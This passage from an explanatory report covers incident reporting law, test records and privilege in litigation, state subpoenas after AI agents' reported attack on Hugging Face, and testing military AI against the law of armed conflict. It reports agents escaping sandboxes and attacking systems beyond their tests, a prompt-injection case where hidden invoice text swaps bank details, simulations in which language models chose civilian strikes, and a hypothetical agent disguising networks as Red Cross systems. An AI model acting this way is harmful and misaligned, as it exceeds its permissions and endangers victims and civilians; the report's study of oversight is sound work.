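#### Minimum standards and regular reports

Lawmakers could set a minimum standard for testing, as the EU has tried to do. Developers would then gain less from weak tests, because those tests would break the law. But standards go out of date quickly. Astra already resists almost every attack in OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions, so requiring only that test would reveal very little. Detailed standards are also expensive to follow, which matters more to a new company than to OpenAI.

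The law could instead require companies to report on fixed dates, whatever their tests find. Arnold and Llerena favour this for most matters, and cite METR's argument that it removes the temptation to rush an assessment before a release. Scheduled reports would also cover models that companies use only internally. California's quarterly summaries are a start, but they would reveal more if the law specified what each assessment must include.

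#### Broader but simpler incident reports

Arnold and Llerena also suggest widening the range of reportable incidents to include events that are unexpected, that show advanced ability in a dangerous field, or that reveal a failure of safety or security. A developer could send a short notice while still dealing with the problem and give the details later. States could let companies combine or anonymise reports of less serious events, so that a company wouldn't suffer for looking carefully.

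A broad rule could overwhelm the agency receiving the reports. Astra received 34 serious flags in OpenAI's 54,218 replayed coding tasks. At that rate, a developer whose agents completed a million tasks a day would have about 630 serious flags to consider daily. Most would not be worth a regulator's time, so the rule would need to exclude minor incidents, and someone would have to keep adjusting the threshold. Arnold and Llerena therefore want agencies to have the power to revise the rules and investigate serious cases. They also warn that reports are of little use if they stay in a state agency with limited authority.

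Companies will say more in private, but confidentiality also prevents other testers from learning from their reports. Anthropic, for instance, looked for its own incidents because OpenAI had reported publicly.

#### What California might change

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it. In August 2026, it asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could bypass an outsider's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

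The proposal would cover the attack on Hugging Face without any debate about deception or catastrophe. It might not require a report when agents attack only the developer's own systems, as they did in June, although such an incident could be the earliest warning. OpenAI also wants stronger security against models that get around internal controls, but a security rule doesn't by itself require developers to notify the state when that security fails. The proposal could also leave out smaller models. Guru told the hearing that one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model, and suggested that legislators consider lowering the threshold.

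On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, LAist, 2026). The agencies may be able to ask for better tests, but a governor's order can't change a definition in a statute.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before lawmakers choose stricter rules, but says California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Newsom's office told Mission Local that the state had designed SB 53 to be updated. The law requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The legislature would therefore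 have to take up the definition of a critical safety incident on its own initiative.

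## Test records as evidence in court

A developer that wants to prove it took care needs records of the risks it considered and what it did about them. But the same records also prove that it knew of those risks. If an agent later causes a harm discussed in a memo, both sides may want to use that memo as evidence.

Keeping no test records gives a developer limited protection in a negligence case, because the claimant only has to show that a reasonably careful developer would have known of the danger. Without records, the developer may also be unable to prove that it took precautions. TechTarget's *What to know about red team testing and the law*, an account of a 2026 conference panel, quotes the lawyer David Patariu predicting that regulators and company boards will say "show me the documentation".

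The developer's actual knowledge matters more if the claimant alleges recklessness. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document each decision to reduce safeguards before making it, including the risk assessment, the containment they relied on and who approved it. They think a documented risk analysis can be an effective defence to recklessness. The analysis would have to be sensible, because a memo that put the chance of an escape at 20% and approved the test without explaining why would give the claimant the proof that the developer knew of the risk.

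### What a test leaves behind

| Record | What it could prove for the developer | What it could prove for the claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Scope document | Testers set limits and stop conditions | Nobody enforced those limits on the network |
| Approval to switch off safeguards | A manager weighed the risk and named the barriers that remained | The manager knew the model was dangerous and which barriers were missing |
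| Logs | Staff stopped the run soon after the first sign of trouble | The first sign came days before anyone acted |
| Severity ratings | The team fixed the worst problems first | The developer itself considered the danger serious |
| Unfixed findings | Someone had a good reason to accept a small risk | The developer knew about the flaw and released the agent anyway |

The reasons behind a decision often matter more than the decision. A note written on June 27 explaining why OpenAI's on-call staff thought the ExploitGym run could continue would help the company, because without one a jury would have only the staff's advice and what happened next to consider.

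Routine records made at the time are also easier for a developer to use in court. A claimant can normally use a company's own statements against it, but a company relying on its own records usually has to show that it made them in the ordinary course of business. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the US Supreme Court kept out a railway's accident report because the railway had prepared it mainly for litigation.

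Developers have less reason to worry about recording repairs, because American courts generally don't let a claimant use a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was careless.

### Privilege and work product

In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Two exceptions matter to testers. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a lawyer and a client made to get or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers documents that a party or its representatives, including consultants, prepare because they expect litigation.

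Attorney-client privilege is stronger than work-product protection, which a claimant can overcome by showing a serious enough need for the document. If the developer had since retired the model, the claimant could argue such a need because nobody could repeat the test. Neither exception protects the underlying facts. If an engineer saw an agent leave its sandbox, the claimant can ask her about it under oath, even if her email to the company's lawyer is privileged.

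Copying a lawyer into an email doesn't make it privileged, as the security consultant Kip Boyle told the conference panel. Patariu added that claiming privilege after a product team has run the test will look like an attempt to hide the documents.

### The data-breach rulings

No court appears to have ruled on whether an AI red-team report is privileged. The closest decisions concern reports that hacked companies commissioned, usually through their lawyers, to find out how the hackers got in. Customers or clients who sued the companies asked for the reports.

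After hackers stole customers' card details, the retailer Target ran two investigations. One established how the breach happened so that the company could respond, and Target didn't claim privilege over it. In the other, a separate team informed the company's lawyers so that they could advise it and prepare its defence. In 2015, a judge ruled that most of the second team's material was privileged, but Target had to hand over emails in which its chief executive updated the board.

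In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over the security company Mandiant's report on a breach that affected about 106 million people. The bank's lawyers had hired Mandiant, but the bank already had a contract with the company for the same work. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm’s Incident Response Report* (2020), the judge found the two scopes of work "identical". The bank first paid Mandiant from a budget for "business critical" expenses and only later reclassified the cost as legal. About 50 employees outside the legal department received the report, as did regulators and an auditor.

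The law firm Clark Hill argued that it had copied Target's approach. In *Wengui v. Clark Hill PLC et al* (Boasberg, 2021), the judge found little evidence of a separate business investigation. The firm's usual security supplier seemed to have stopped work two days after the attack began, just as the lawyers' consultant, Duff & Phelps, started. Clark Hill had also weakened its argument by saying, to avoid answering questions about the attack, that its understanding came solely from its outside lawyers and their consultants. If so, there was no other investigation for it to rely on. The consultant's report contained pages of advice on improving security, and the firm had shared it with its IT staff and the FBI.

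Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores, lost later in 2021. Its lawyers had hired the investigators, but the contract's stated purpose was to find out whether anyone had compromised the company's data. The company's own witness accepted that the investigators would have done the work even without a lawsuit.

In all three cases the companies lost, the judge concluded that the business would have needed much the same report without a lawsuit. Target had a separate report for its business needs. The credit agency Experian, which won in 2017, had withheld the full report from its own incident response team, which suggested the report was for the lawyers.

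Not all lawyers accept the stricter approach. Hogan Lovells' *Cyber investigations and privilege* argues that the Capital One ruling conflicts with more flexible decisions, and that a report deserves protection if preparing for litigation was a key reason for it, even if there were also business reasons. This test would protect more reports, but a company would still have to show that litigation was a key reason.

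### Whether a red-team report would qualify

A routine red-team report probably wouldn't qualify for work-product protection, even if lawyers ordered it. Developers test agents to decide whether to release them and what to fix, which are business purposes. A company that must also document its adversarial testing under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act would struggle to argue that it wrote the report because it expected to be sued. Its argument would be weaker than the one Capital One made for its data-breach report, because a hacked bank has good reason to expect a lawsuit, whereas an agent still in testing may not have harmed anyone.

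The argument for privilege is stronger when lawyers do the testing. *Legal red teaming* (Blair, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which lawyers write prompts meant to make a model break the law, then score each response from 1 to 5 for legal risk. The scores depend on legal judgment, so a company could call them legal advice. But the riskiest responses go to developers to fix, and a judge following Clark Hill might treat the exercise as product testing even though lawyers carried it out.

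A test run after an incident has the best chance of being protected from disclosure. Suppose an agent escapes its sandbox and a victim threatens to sue. The developer's engineers investigate, repair the sandbox and write an ordinary report. The lawyers separately hire testers to find out whether a cheaper barrier would have stopped the agent, and only the legal team sees the results. This closely resembles Target's arrangement. The developer would have to hand over the engineers' report but could probably withhold the lawyers' test results.

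Privilege can also limit a company's defense at trial, because the company generally can't use part of a privileged report to prove that it was careful while refusing to show the other side the rest. A developer that claims privilege over all its red-teaming records may therefore have to choose between giving up the privilege and defending itself without its best evidence.

California protects a lawyer's own work even when nobody expects a lawsuit, but an engineer's test log isn't a lawyer's work. English law protects a test report only if it was written mainly to prepare for litigation. In *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), a railway had to disclose an accident report because the report was meant at least as much for improving safety as for the railway's legal defence.

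### The dispute over California's subpoena

Governments can demand test records before any lawsuit begins. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The subpoena sought more details about the security of the company's models and the risks they pose (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

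Less than seven weeks later, the state sued. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state says these contained only "high-level descriptions" of selected incidents. If that is right, the state hadn't received the internal records that would show who knew what in May and June.

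OpenAI disputes the general charge. It told CNBC, in a statement Smalley quotes, that it had engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office and would continue to share information. Press reports don't explain whether OpenAI claimed privilege over its internal records, objected to the breadth of the demands or needed more time. Companies often take months to search and review records on this scale, so a thin early response doesn't prove obstruction. Now that the state has sued, it can demand documents through discovery and ask a judge to rule on any claim of privilege.

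OpenAI may find it hard to claim privilege over its main investigation. While it was still under way, a spokesperson promised to send a technical report to the authorities and publish the findings, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. That promise suggests the investigation had purposes beyond litigation. Separate advice from the company's lawyers could still be privileged.

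Delaware has also subpoenaed records, as Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) is the clearest example of such a demand. It covers all documents on the tests that led to the intrusion, earlier versions of each document, and the name of every employee who has raised a concern about the safety of model testing. If OpenAI withholds a document as privileged, it must list the author, the recipients, the date and the reason. If it has destroyed a document, it must explain who destroyed it, when and why.

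Alabama's demands show why quietly softening a record is a bad idea. If a manager changes a severity rating from "critical" to "moderate", investigators may get both versions and ask why it changed. The request for names could also discourage employees from raising concerns, or it could protect them by showing that they did. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues separately told OpenAI not to punish staff who report unlawful or harmful activity.

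### Preserving the logs

The 15 attorneys general also told OpenAI on August 3 to keep all potentially relevant material, and warned of penalties for spoliation, the loss or destruction of evidence. Under American law, the duty to preserve evidence usually begins earlier, as soon as a person or company reasonably expects litigation. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that it didn't expect a claim once it had connected its agents to the attack on July 20.

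Evidence from tests of agents is unusually easy to lose. Testers reset the sandbox between runs, logging software may delete old files automatically, and developers replace models every few months. Once a lawsuit looks likely, someone has to stop the automatic deletion and save the affected machines before anyone rebuilds them. The developer should also keep the exact model and its settings, because the logs may show what the agent did but not how often it would do it again.

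The consequences of losing records depend partly on why they were lost. In federal court, if a company carelessly loses electronic records that nobody can replace, the judge can order measures to offset the harm to the other side. The judge must find that the company meant to keep the records from the other side before telling the jury to assume they were unfavourable. Knowingly destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. This could apply to an engineer who deletes the logs after an agent escapes, even if the engineer committed no crime in the escape itself.

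Logs may contain strangers' emails and passwords, so keeping all of them forever is a poor solution. A developer can set a normal deletion schedule, suspend it for the test runs in dispute, and restrict who can open those files.

### What secrecy costs other people

The steps that protect a report's privilege also make it less useful. Advice published on LexBlog after the Clark Hill ruling recommends that companies share a privileged report only with people who need it to give legal advice, and that they leave out suggestions for fixing the problem. It also warns that giving the report to the police could forfeit the privilege. If a developer followed this advice after an agent escaped and had no other report, the people who best understood the escape would write for lawyers and leave out how to prevent another.

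Outsiders are also harmed, because the supplier of a sandbox component can't fix a flaw it never hears about, and other developers may be running the same test.

Capital One argued that making reports available to claimants also does harm, because companies would avoid hiring investigators in advance, or would choose unfamiliar ones after a breach, to protect their claim to secrecy. For agents, this could mean hiring testers who don't know which permissions the agent has. The judge replied that companies could use different suppliers, teams or scopes of work. That is reasonable for a bank, but a small developer may not be able to afford two investigations.

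Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by borrowing a rule from aviation. American law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, but claimants can still prove the facts in other ways. A similar rule for reports on escaped agents would let investigators write frankly about causes, and victims could still use the logs.

### One finding, recorded well and badly

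Suppose a developer sells the invoice agent to other companies. Before release, testers find that hidden text in an invoice can make the agent replace a supplier's bank details. The developer changes the product so that it prompts a person to confirm any new details by phone, and tests the change 600 times without a failure. The table compares two ways of recording this work.

| | Recorded well | Recorded badly |
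|---|---|---|
| Finding | "Hidden text changed the account number in 4 of 200 runs", with the model version and logs | "Bank details thing is a disaster lol", in a team chat |
| Severity | "4 out of 5: could send a customer's money to a criminal" | "Critical", changed to "medium" the next day without a reason |
| Decision | "Require confirmation by phone", with the approving manager's name and the date | Ticket closed as "won't fix" |
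| Retest | "No unconfirmed change in 600 runs", with the logs | Nothing on file, and the logs deleted after 90 days |
| Remaining risk | "Staff may call a number printed on the fake invoice. The setup guide tells them to use the number on file." | "If this ships we're liable for everything", copied to a lawyer |

Two years later, a clerk at a customer's office receives a forged invoice and calls the number printed on it. A criminal answers and confirms the new account. The customer loses $400,000 and sues the developer.

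With the good record, the customer can still prove that the developer knew about the attack and even foresaw the clerk's mistake, but the record also shows what the developer did about both. The dispute narrows to whether a line in the setup guide was enough or the product should have displayed the supplier's number on the screen. The developer could lose that argument, because its 600 runs tested the agent and not the clerks.

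With the bad record, the customer's lawyer shows the jury the chat, the changed rating and the closed ticket. The message about liability probably isn't privileged, because it was part of a discussion among engineers and wasn't a request for the lawyer's advice. A manager testifies that "won't fix" meant only that the team wouldn't retrain the model, since the phone check dealt with the problem. She is telling the truth, but the engineer who ran the retest has left the company, and nobody can find the results.

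## Testing military agents against the law of armed conflict

Before soldiers use a new weapon, government lawyers may have to decide whether anyone could use it lawfully. If the weapon contains an AI agent or gets its targets from one, the lawyers need records of how the agent behaved in tests.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies to states and people, so an agent can't break it, but a commander can break it by acting on an agent's bad advice.

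Under the principle of distinction, forces may attack fighters and military objectives but not civilians or civilian objects. Under proportionality, they may not attack a military objective if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule on precautions requires them to do everything feasible to reduce harm to civilians, even if that harm wouldn't be excessive.

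Suppose an agent recommends bombing an enemy command post next to a clinic. The commander must first establish that the building is a command post (distinction), then weigh its military value against the likely deaths in the clinic (proportionality). Precautions might include using a smaller bomb or waiting until the clinic closes for the night.

Whether an attack is lawful depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In an example from Buchan (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, a soldier who fires blindly into a wood because she hears rustling is probably carrying out an unlawful indiscriminate attack, but the same shots are probably lawful if she has intelligence that the enemy is about to attack from there.

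### Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies in peacetime as well as in war.

More than 170 states have joined the treaty, but Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 are known to conduct reviews. The United States and Israel haven't joined but review weapons anyway. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 is customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, think Article 36 arguably is customary law. Buchan instead finds a narrower duty in the general obligation to "ensure respect" for the law of armed conflict. This duty would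 require a review before forces use a weapon, but not while engineers are still designing it, so a red team's results might not reach a lawyer until the design is finished and expensive to change.

A weapon is something that can injure people or damage property, and some states include software that disables a network or deletes data. A means of warfare is equipment that isn't itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. A method is a way of using either, such as sending a swarm of drones. Reviews begin when a state first studies the idea for a weapon and become more thorough as it develops, buys or adopts the weapon. A state that buys a weapon must do its own review rather than rely on the seller's assurances or another state's approval.

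Reviewers consider an agent's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. Expected use in war includes an enemy's attempts to deceive the agent, and Buchan treats these as something reviewers must address. An enemy could, for example, alter the appearance of a school bus so that a targeting system mistakes it for a military vehicle. Red-team tests of such deception are therefore relevant to a review, but states usually keep their reviews secret, so outsiders can rarely tell whether the lawyers saw such tests.

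### American policy and the EU's exclusion

Pentagon policy requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough. Reviewers ask whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering by design, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. They can also recommend restrictions, training or rules of engagement.

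The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, last revised in January 2023, requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before forces use them. The directive also calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but that phrase lacks a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

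The deputy defence secretary can waive most of the senior review when there is an urgent military need. In 2019 the Pentagon told Breaking Defense that it had never required a weapon to go through the review. Either no weapon had qualified for review, or officials had granted waivers. The Institute for Law & AI lists a policy on such waivers among the notable parts of the defence act for fiscal year 2026. Legislative text from Congress would make the defence secretary tell lawmakers why each waiver was necessary, what it covers and how long it should last.

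The directive is under revision. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that a memorandum President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, requires the Pentagon to update it. Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) says the Pentagon had 90 days, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also puts the deadline in early September. No replacement appears to have been made public by early December, so a military team should confirm which version applies to its work. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a rushed update could put American and allied forces at risk, and asked what would protect them if the new version shortened testing or limited human judgement.

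Congress may put parts of the policy into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would codify the senior review, require weapons to record how they select targets, and create a repository of failures and near misses. The bill would also require the Pentagon's operational testing office to ensure that the weapons work against enemies who adapt. But the Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on December 8. The June provisions may have changed during negotiations, and they will bind the Pentagon only if the bill becomes law.

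The EU's AI Act doesn't set a testing standard for European forces, because Article 2(3) excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. If a company sells the same image-recognition system to an army and to a city's police, the police version still has to comply with the Act. The exclusion doesn't change EU member states' obligations under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a treaty they have all joined.

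### Agents that only recommend targets

Many military agents will be decision-support systems, which advise people but leave the choice to them. Buchan thinks such a system is a means of warfare if it processes information for targeting, but not if it only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate. He applies this to three systems Israel used in Gaza. Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups, Gospel identifies buildings, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. In his view, all three need a review even though people decide whether to strike.

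Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both used to work at the Pentagon, say in the Council on Foreign Relations article *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that systems that recommend targets "are not weapon systems." This doesn't necessarily contradict Buchan, because a means of warfare need not be a weapon. But the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so an American targeting agent might not need a review that Article 36 would require in Britain.

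A more practical approach is to ask whether the law regulates anything the agent does. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja recommend this in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). It suits agents because their jobs can change without new hardware. The Pentagon's Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video, but operators experimented with it and turned it into a targeting tool. Assaad and Dorsey think a change like that should trigger a new review. An agent's job might change that much with only one extra permission, such as letting a program that tracks supply lorries also nominate enemy lorries for attack.

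An Article 36 review can miss the main danger. Assaad and Dorsey accept that Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass one, but they think the greater problem was how people used the systems, which produced targets so quickly that commanders had trouble complying with the law.

### Updates made within hours

McKee and Colclough describe an exercise in which the enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and autonomous weapons stop recognising them. Engineers could retrain the software in hours, but a new legal review at army headquarters might take much longer.

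Under army rules, soldiers who modify a weapon need a new legal opinion if they substantially change its intended use or expected effects. Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review if, for instance, the algorithms or the enemy's expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Buchan also looks for a material change, which would include letting defensive software attack enemy networks but not making a drone lighter. Australia goes further and reviews an autonomous weapon throughout its life.

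The tyre update doesn't clearly require a new review under these rules, because the army still wants to hit tanks. But a model that has learned to associate tyres with tanks might start attacking farm trailers or a lorry on its way to a garage, which would change its effects without anyone intending it. Only a test can reveal this, so the lawyers may need test results before they can say whether the update needs a review.

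McKee and Colclough suggest letting unit lawyers do preliminary reviews, letting regional commands approve changes to a system that headquarters has already reviewed, and setting up a board to fast-track urgent cases. Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers in the field would always understand the technology well enough. As a compromise, headquarters could approve a class of updates in advance, as long as each one passes a fixed set of tests. For example, the tyre update might have to classify 2,000 images of civilian vehicles carrying tyres, and would go back to headquarters if it made more than two mistakes. A computer could run that test in minutes, but a red team would have to keep adding images as the enemy changed its methods of deception.

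### Simulated wars between language models

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tried to measure how often language models choose unlawful targets. He ran 90 simulated conflicts, 30 for each of three models. In each, six agents running on the same model played six fictional countries for 14 turns. An agent could take three actions per turn from a list of 30 that included five strikes on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as railway stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals.

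| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation (95% confidence interval) | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) | 14.77 |

The only statistically significant difference in the number of civilian strikes was between LLaMA and Gemini. The models didn't differ significantly on dual-use strikes, which can be lawful if the target serves a military purpose and the expected harm isn't excessive.

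Drinkall also gave each dual-use or civilian target a casualty score based on three historical attacks, ranging from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average score of the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, an increase that a single-turn test would miss.

All three models were superseded long ago, so the figures are weak evidence about the agents that armed forces could buy now. The set-up was also artificial. Half of the listed actions were strikes, which Drinkall admits may have encouraged aggression, and a real planning agent wouldn't normally find a refugee camp on a list of targets. Each simulation had six agents that could take up to three actions in each of 14 turns, for a maximum of 252 choices. If the agents used all of them, LLaMA chose a civilian target only about 1.4% of the time, yet two-thirds of its simulations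 included at least one such strike.

### How often an agent may be wrong

The law of armed conflict sets no maximum failure rate. Kwik (2025) explains in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* that the law permits decisions made without certainty if they are reasonable. Each attack is also judged separately, whereas a failure rate describes many attacks. A commander can't use a low failure rate to determine whether the vehicle on the screen is a school bus, but the rate helps show how carefully someone should check.

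A high accuracy score can mislead reviewers. Suppose an agent classifies both military and civilian vehicles correctly 99% of the time, and it scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. It correctly identifies 99 of the military vehicles, but it also marks 99 of the 9,900 civilian vehicles as military. Half of its recommended targets are therefore civilian, although the supplier can truthfully advertise 99% accuracy. If the same agent scanned a column in which nearly every vehicle was military, almost all of its recommendations would be right. Reviewers therefore need to know where commanders will use the agent as well as how it scored.

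Several people share the decision about how much error to accept. The reviewer advises whether forces can use the agent lawfully and under what conditions, senior officials decide whether to field it, and a commander decides on each attack. Comparing the agent with human officers, which Drinkall didn't do, would help them decide. But relying on an agent isn't automatically lawful just because it makes fewer mistakes than tired officers. If a quick second look would catch most of its remaining mistakes, the rule on precautions probably requires one.

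### Whether a test can measure proportionality

Distinction partly concerns facts, so testers can mark an agent's answers right or wrong. Proportionality requires comparing civilian lives with a military advantage, and experienced commanders may reach different answers.

In *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, Callahan (2025) proposes testing the agent's reasoning in simulated scenarios. Testers could check whether the agent offers less harmful options, such as a smaller munition or a different angle of attack, and whether it advises against a strike when the expected harm is excessive. Assaad and Dorsey are more sceptical, arguing that designers rarely build in safeguards for proportionality and that doing so is arguably impossible.

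Testers can measure some of what goes into a proportionality judgement. They can compare the agent's casualty estimates with what happened in past strikes. They can also present the same command post twice, once with two civilians nearby and once with 200. If the agent recommends the same bomb both times, it isn't taking civilian harm into account properly, however much harm one considers excessive. An agent that passed such tests would give more useful advice, but passing wouldn't prove that any particular strike was proportionate, which the commander would still have to decide from the facts at the time.

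### Whether forces must run every test they can

The duty to take every feasible precaution may also require armed forces to run every feasible test. Shoker and Dorsey argue in *Testing the Limits* that technology can raise the legal standard by making more precautions possible. On this view, an army would struggle to justify not testing whether its agent mistakes tractors for rocket launchers if the test took only an afternoon. A six-month trial during an invasion, however, might not be feasible.

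The best objection is that the treaty's detailed rules on precautions apply to people who plan or decide on attacks, not to engineers who test a system months earlier. Article 36 clearly covers that earlier stage, but it doesn't specify how much testing is enough.

The argument for a duty to test becomes much stronger after something has gone wrong. Kwik imagines a language model that helps officers analyse targets. Under pressure, the officers phrase their requests urgently, and the model prioritises speed over accuracy. Earlier tests didn't reveal this, and many of the targets they approve turn out to be civilian. Kwik regards the first failures as a genuine accident. Testers who simulated the stress of battle might have found the problem, but they might also have missed it by writing calmer requests because they knew they were safe. He argues that once the force knows about the problem,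 the spirit of the law requires it to take all feasible steps to prevent a recurrence. He accepts that his wider system of repeated assessment isn't binding under stricter readings of the law.

A standard that rises with a force's abilities could discourage the force from acquiring them. According to Shoker and Dorsey, the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025. A government lawyer might later argue that more checks weren't feasible with so few people. A court or investigator should give that argument little weight if the government itself cut the staff.

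### When an agent borrows the Red Cross

Some legal failures may come from agents that nobody thinks of as weapons. In the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese consider an agent that defends a military network and learns by trial and error to reduce successful attacks. Its data might show that attackers tend to avoid the International Committee of the Red Cross's systems. If the agent can create decoys, it could disguise the military network as a Red Cross one without anyone suggesting it.

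Kwik and Wiese argue that it would be unlawful for a military AI agent to disguise itself with a protected sign even if its operators neither intended nor foresaw it, because the ban on misusing these signs is absolute. It wouldn't matter whether the disguise fooled a person, another AI or nobody. Imitating an ordinary civilian network seems permissible if the agent is only defending itself, but lawyers disagree about imitating an enemy network. It is also unclear which digital details count as protected signs. A red cross shown on a website clearly counts, but it is less clear whether an internet address does.

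The scenario of a military agent creating decoys that imitate Red Cross systems is hypothetical, but a red team could test for it with few resources. The team could put the agent in a simulated network, include records showing that attackers target Red Cross systems less often, and inspect the decoys the agent creates. Developers could then block the agent from copying certain names, signs and addresses. The Red Cross is also developing a digital emblem with a security certificate, which would be extremely hard for an agent to fake.

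### Whether red-teaming can verify compliance

Callahan makes the most confident case for testing, and thinks a rigorous programme can verify that a system complies with the law. He wants military red teams to try to fool agents into recommending violations, using thousands of ambiguous scenarios, such as a convoy of identical pickup trucks of a kind that both civilians and fighters drive. The results would show operators the agent's weaknesses, and testing would continue after deployment because enemies change their tactics.

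He works for Scale AI, which builds planning software for the Pentagon and develops tests for AI models, so his employer would benefit if armed forces took his advice. One of his examples still supports the need for military tests. Scale and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, found that language models were more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States or Britain than when advising China, Russia or India, a bias that a general test of reasoning wouldn't reveal.

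Shoker and Dorsey object that current tests examine models in calm, controlled conditions and leave out the operators, the chain of command and the pace of war. They write that the United States credits AI systems with generating about 1,000 targets a day in its war with Iran, and that some Israeli soldiers reportedly had 20 seconds to check a target. At that speed, one officer could approve 1,000 targets in under six hours. Spending ten minutes on each target would leave more room for judgement but would require about 21 officers working eight-hour shifts.

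The two sides agree that tests should resemble the agent's real use. Shoker and Dorsey are more persuasive about what a test has to include, since the law applies to the people who approve the strikes. Red-teaming can show that an agent tends to recommend unlawful attacks, which is a good reason to restrict or reject it, but it can't verify that forces will use an agent without that tendency lawfully. To get closer to verifying this, testers would have to put real officers under realistic time pressure, give them some bad recommendations and count how many they approve. Shoker and Dorsey also want states to prove before deployment that their systems can operate within the law, so that the public doesn't have to prove harm afterwards.

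### From a test result to a legal condition

Buchan describes an unmanned vehicle that carries a machine gun and chooses its own targets. The vehicle distinguishes fighters from civilians well when it drives slowly over stable ground in good weather, but much less well when it drives fast over rough ground in bad weather. Suppose the testers' report contains these invented figures:

| Conditions | Civilians in the test | Civilians it tried to shoot | Rate |
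|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, level ground, clear weather | 2,000 | 1 | 0.05% |
| Fast, rough ground, heavy rain | 1,000 | 90 | 9% |
| Slow, level ground, clear weather, farmers carrying long tools | 400 | 60 | 15% |

The reviewer needs all three rows, and the last exists only because a red team thought of farmers.

The reviewer first asks why the vehicle made its one mistake in good conditions. If a camera failed, a maintenance check may be enough. If nobody can explain the mistake, the good score may be partly luck, and Buchan would have the reviewer consider stricter limits, such as direct human control.

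The reviewer could then approve the vehicle for use below 15 km/h, on level ground and in clear weather. In farmland, a person would have to approve each shot. Commanders would receive these conditions as a checklist, and the vehicle's software would enforce the speed limit. Better training data might solve the problem with farmers, but a person should keep approving each shot there until the vehicle passes a new test.

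Rain can start during a mission, so the reviewer also has to ask whether the vehicle can detect it and stop firing. If it can't, and nobody could intervene in time, the condition has no practical effect, and the reviewer should refuse approval for missions on which the weather might change. An American vehicle of this kind might also need the senior approval under Directive 3000.09.

### Who answers for an ignored finding

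Suppose the reviewer imposes those conditions, and a commander sends the vehicle through a village in a storm anyway. It kills six civilians.

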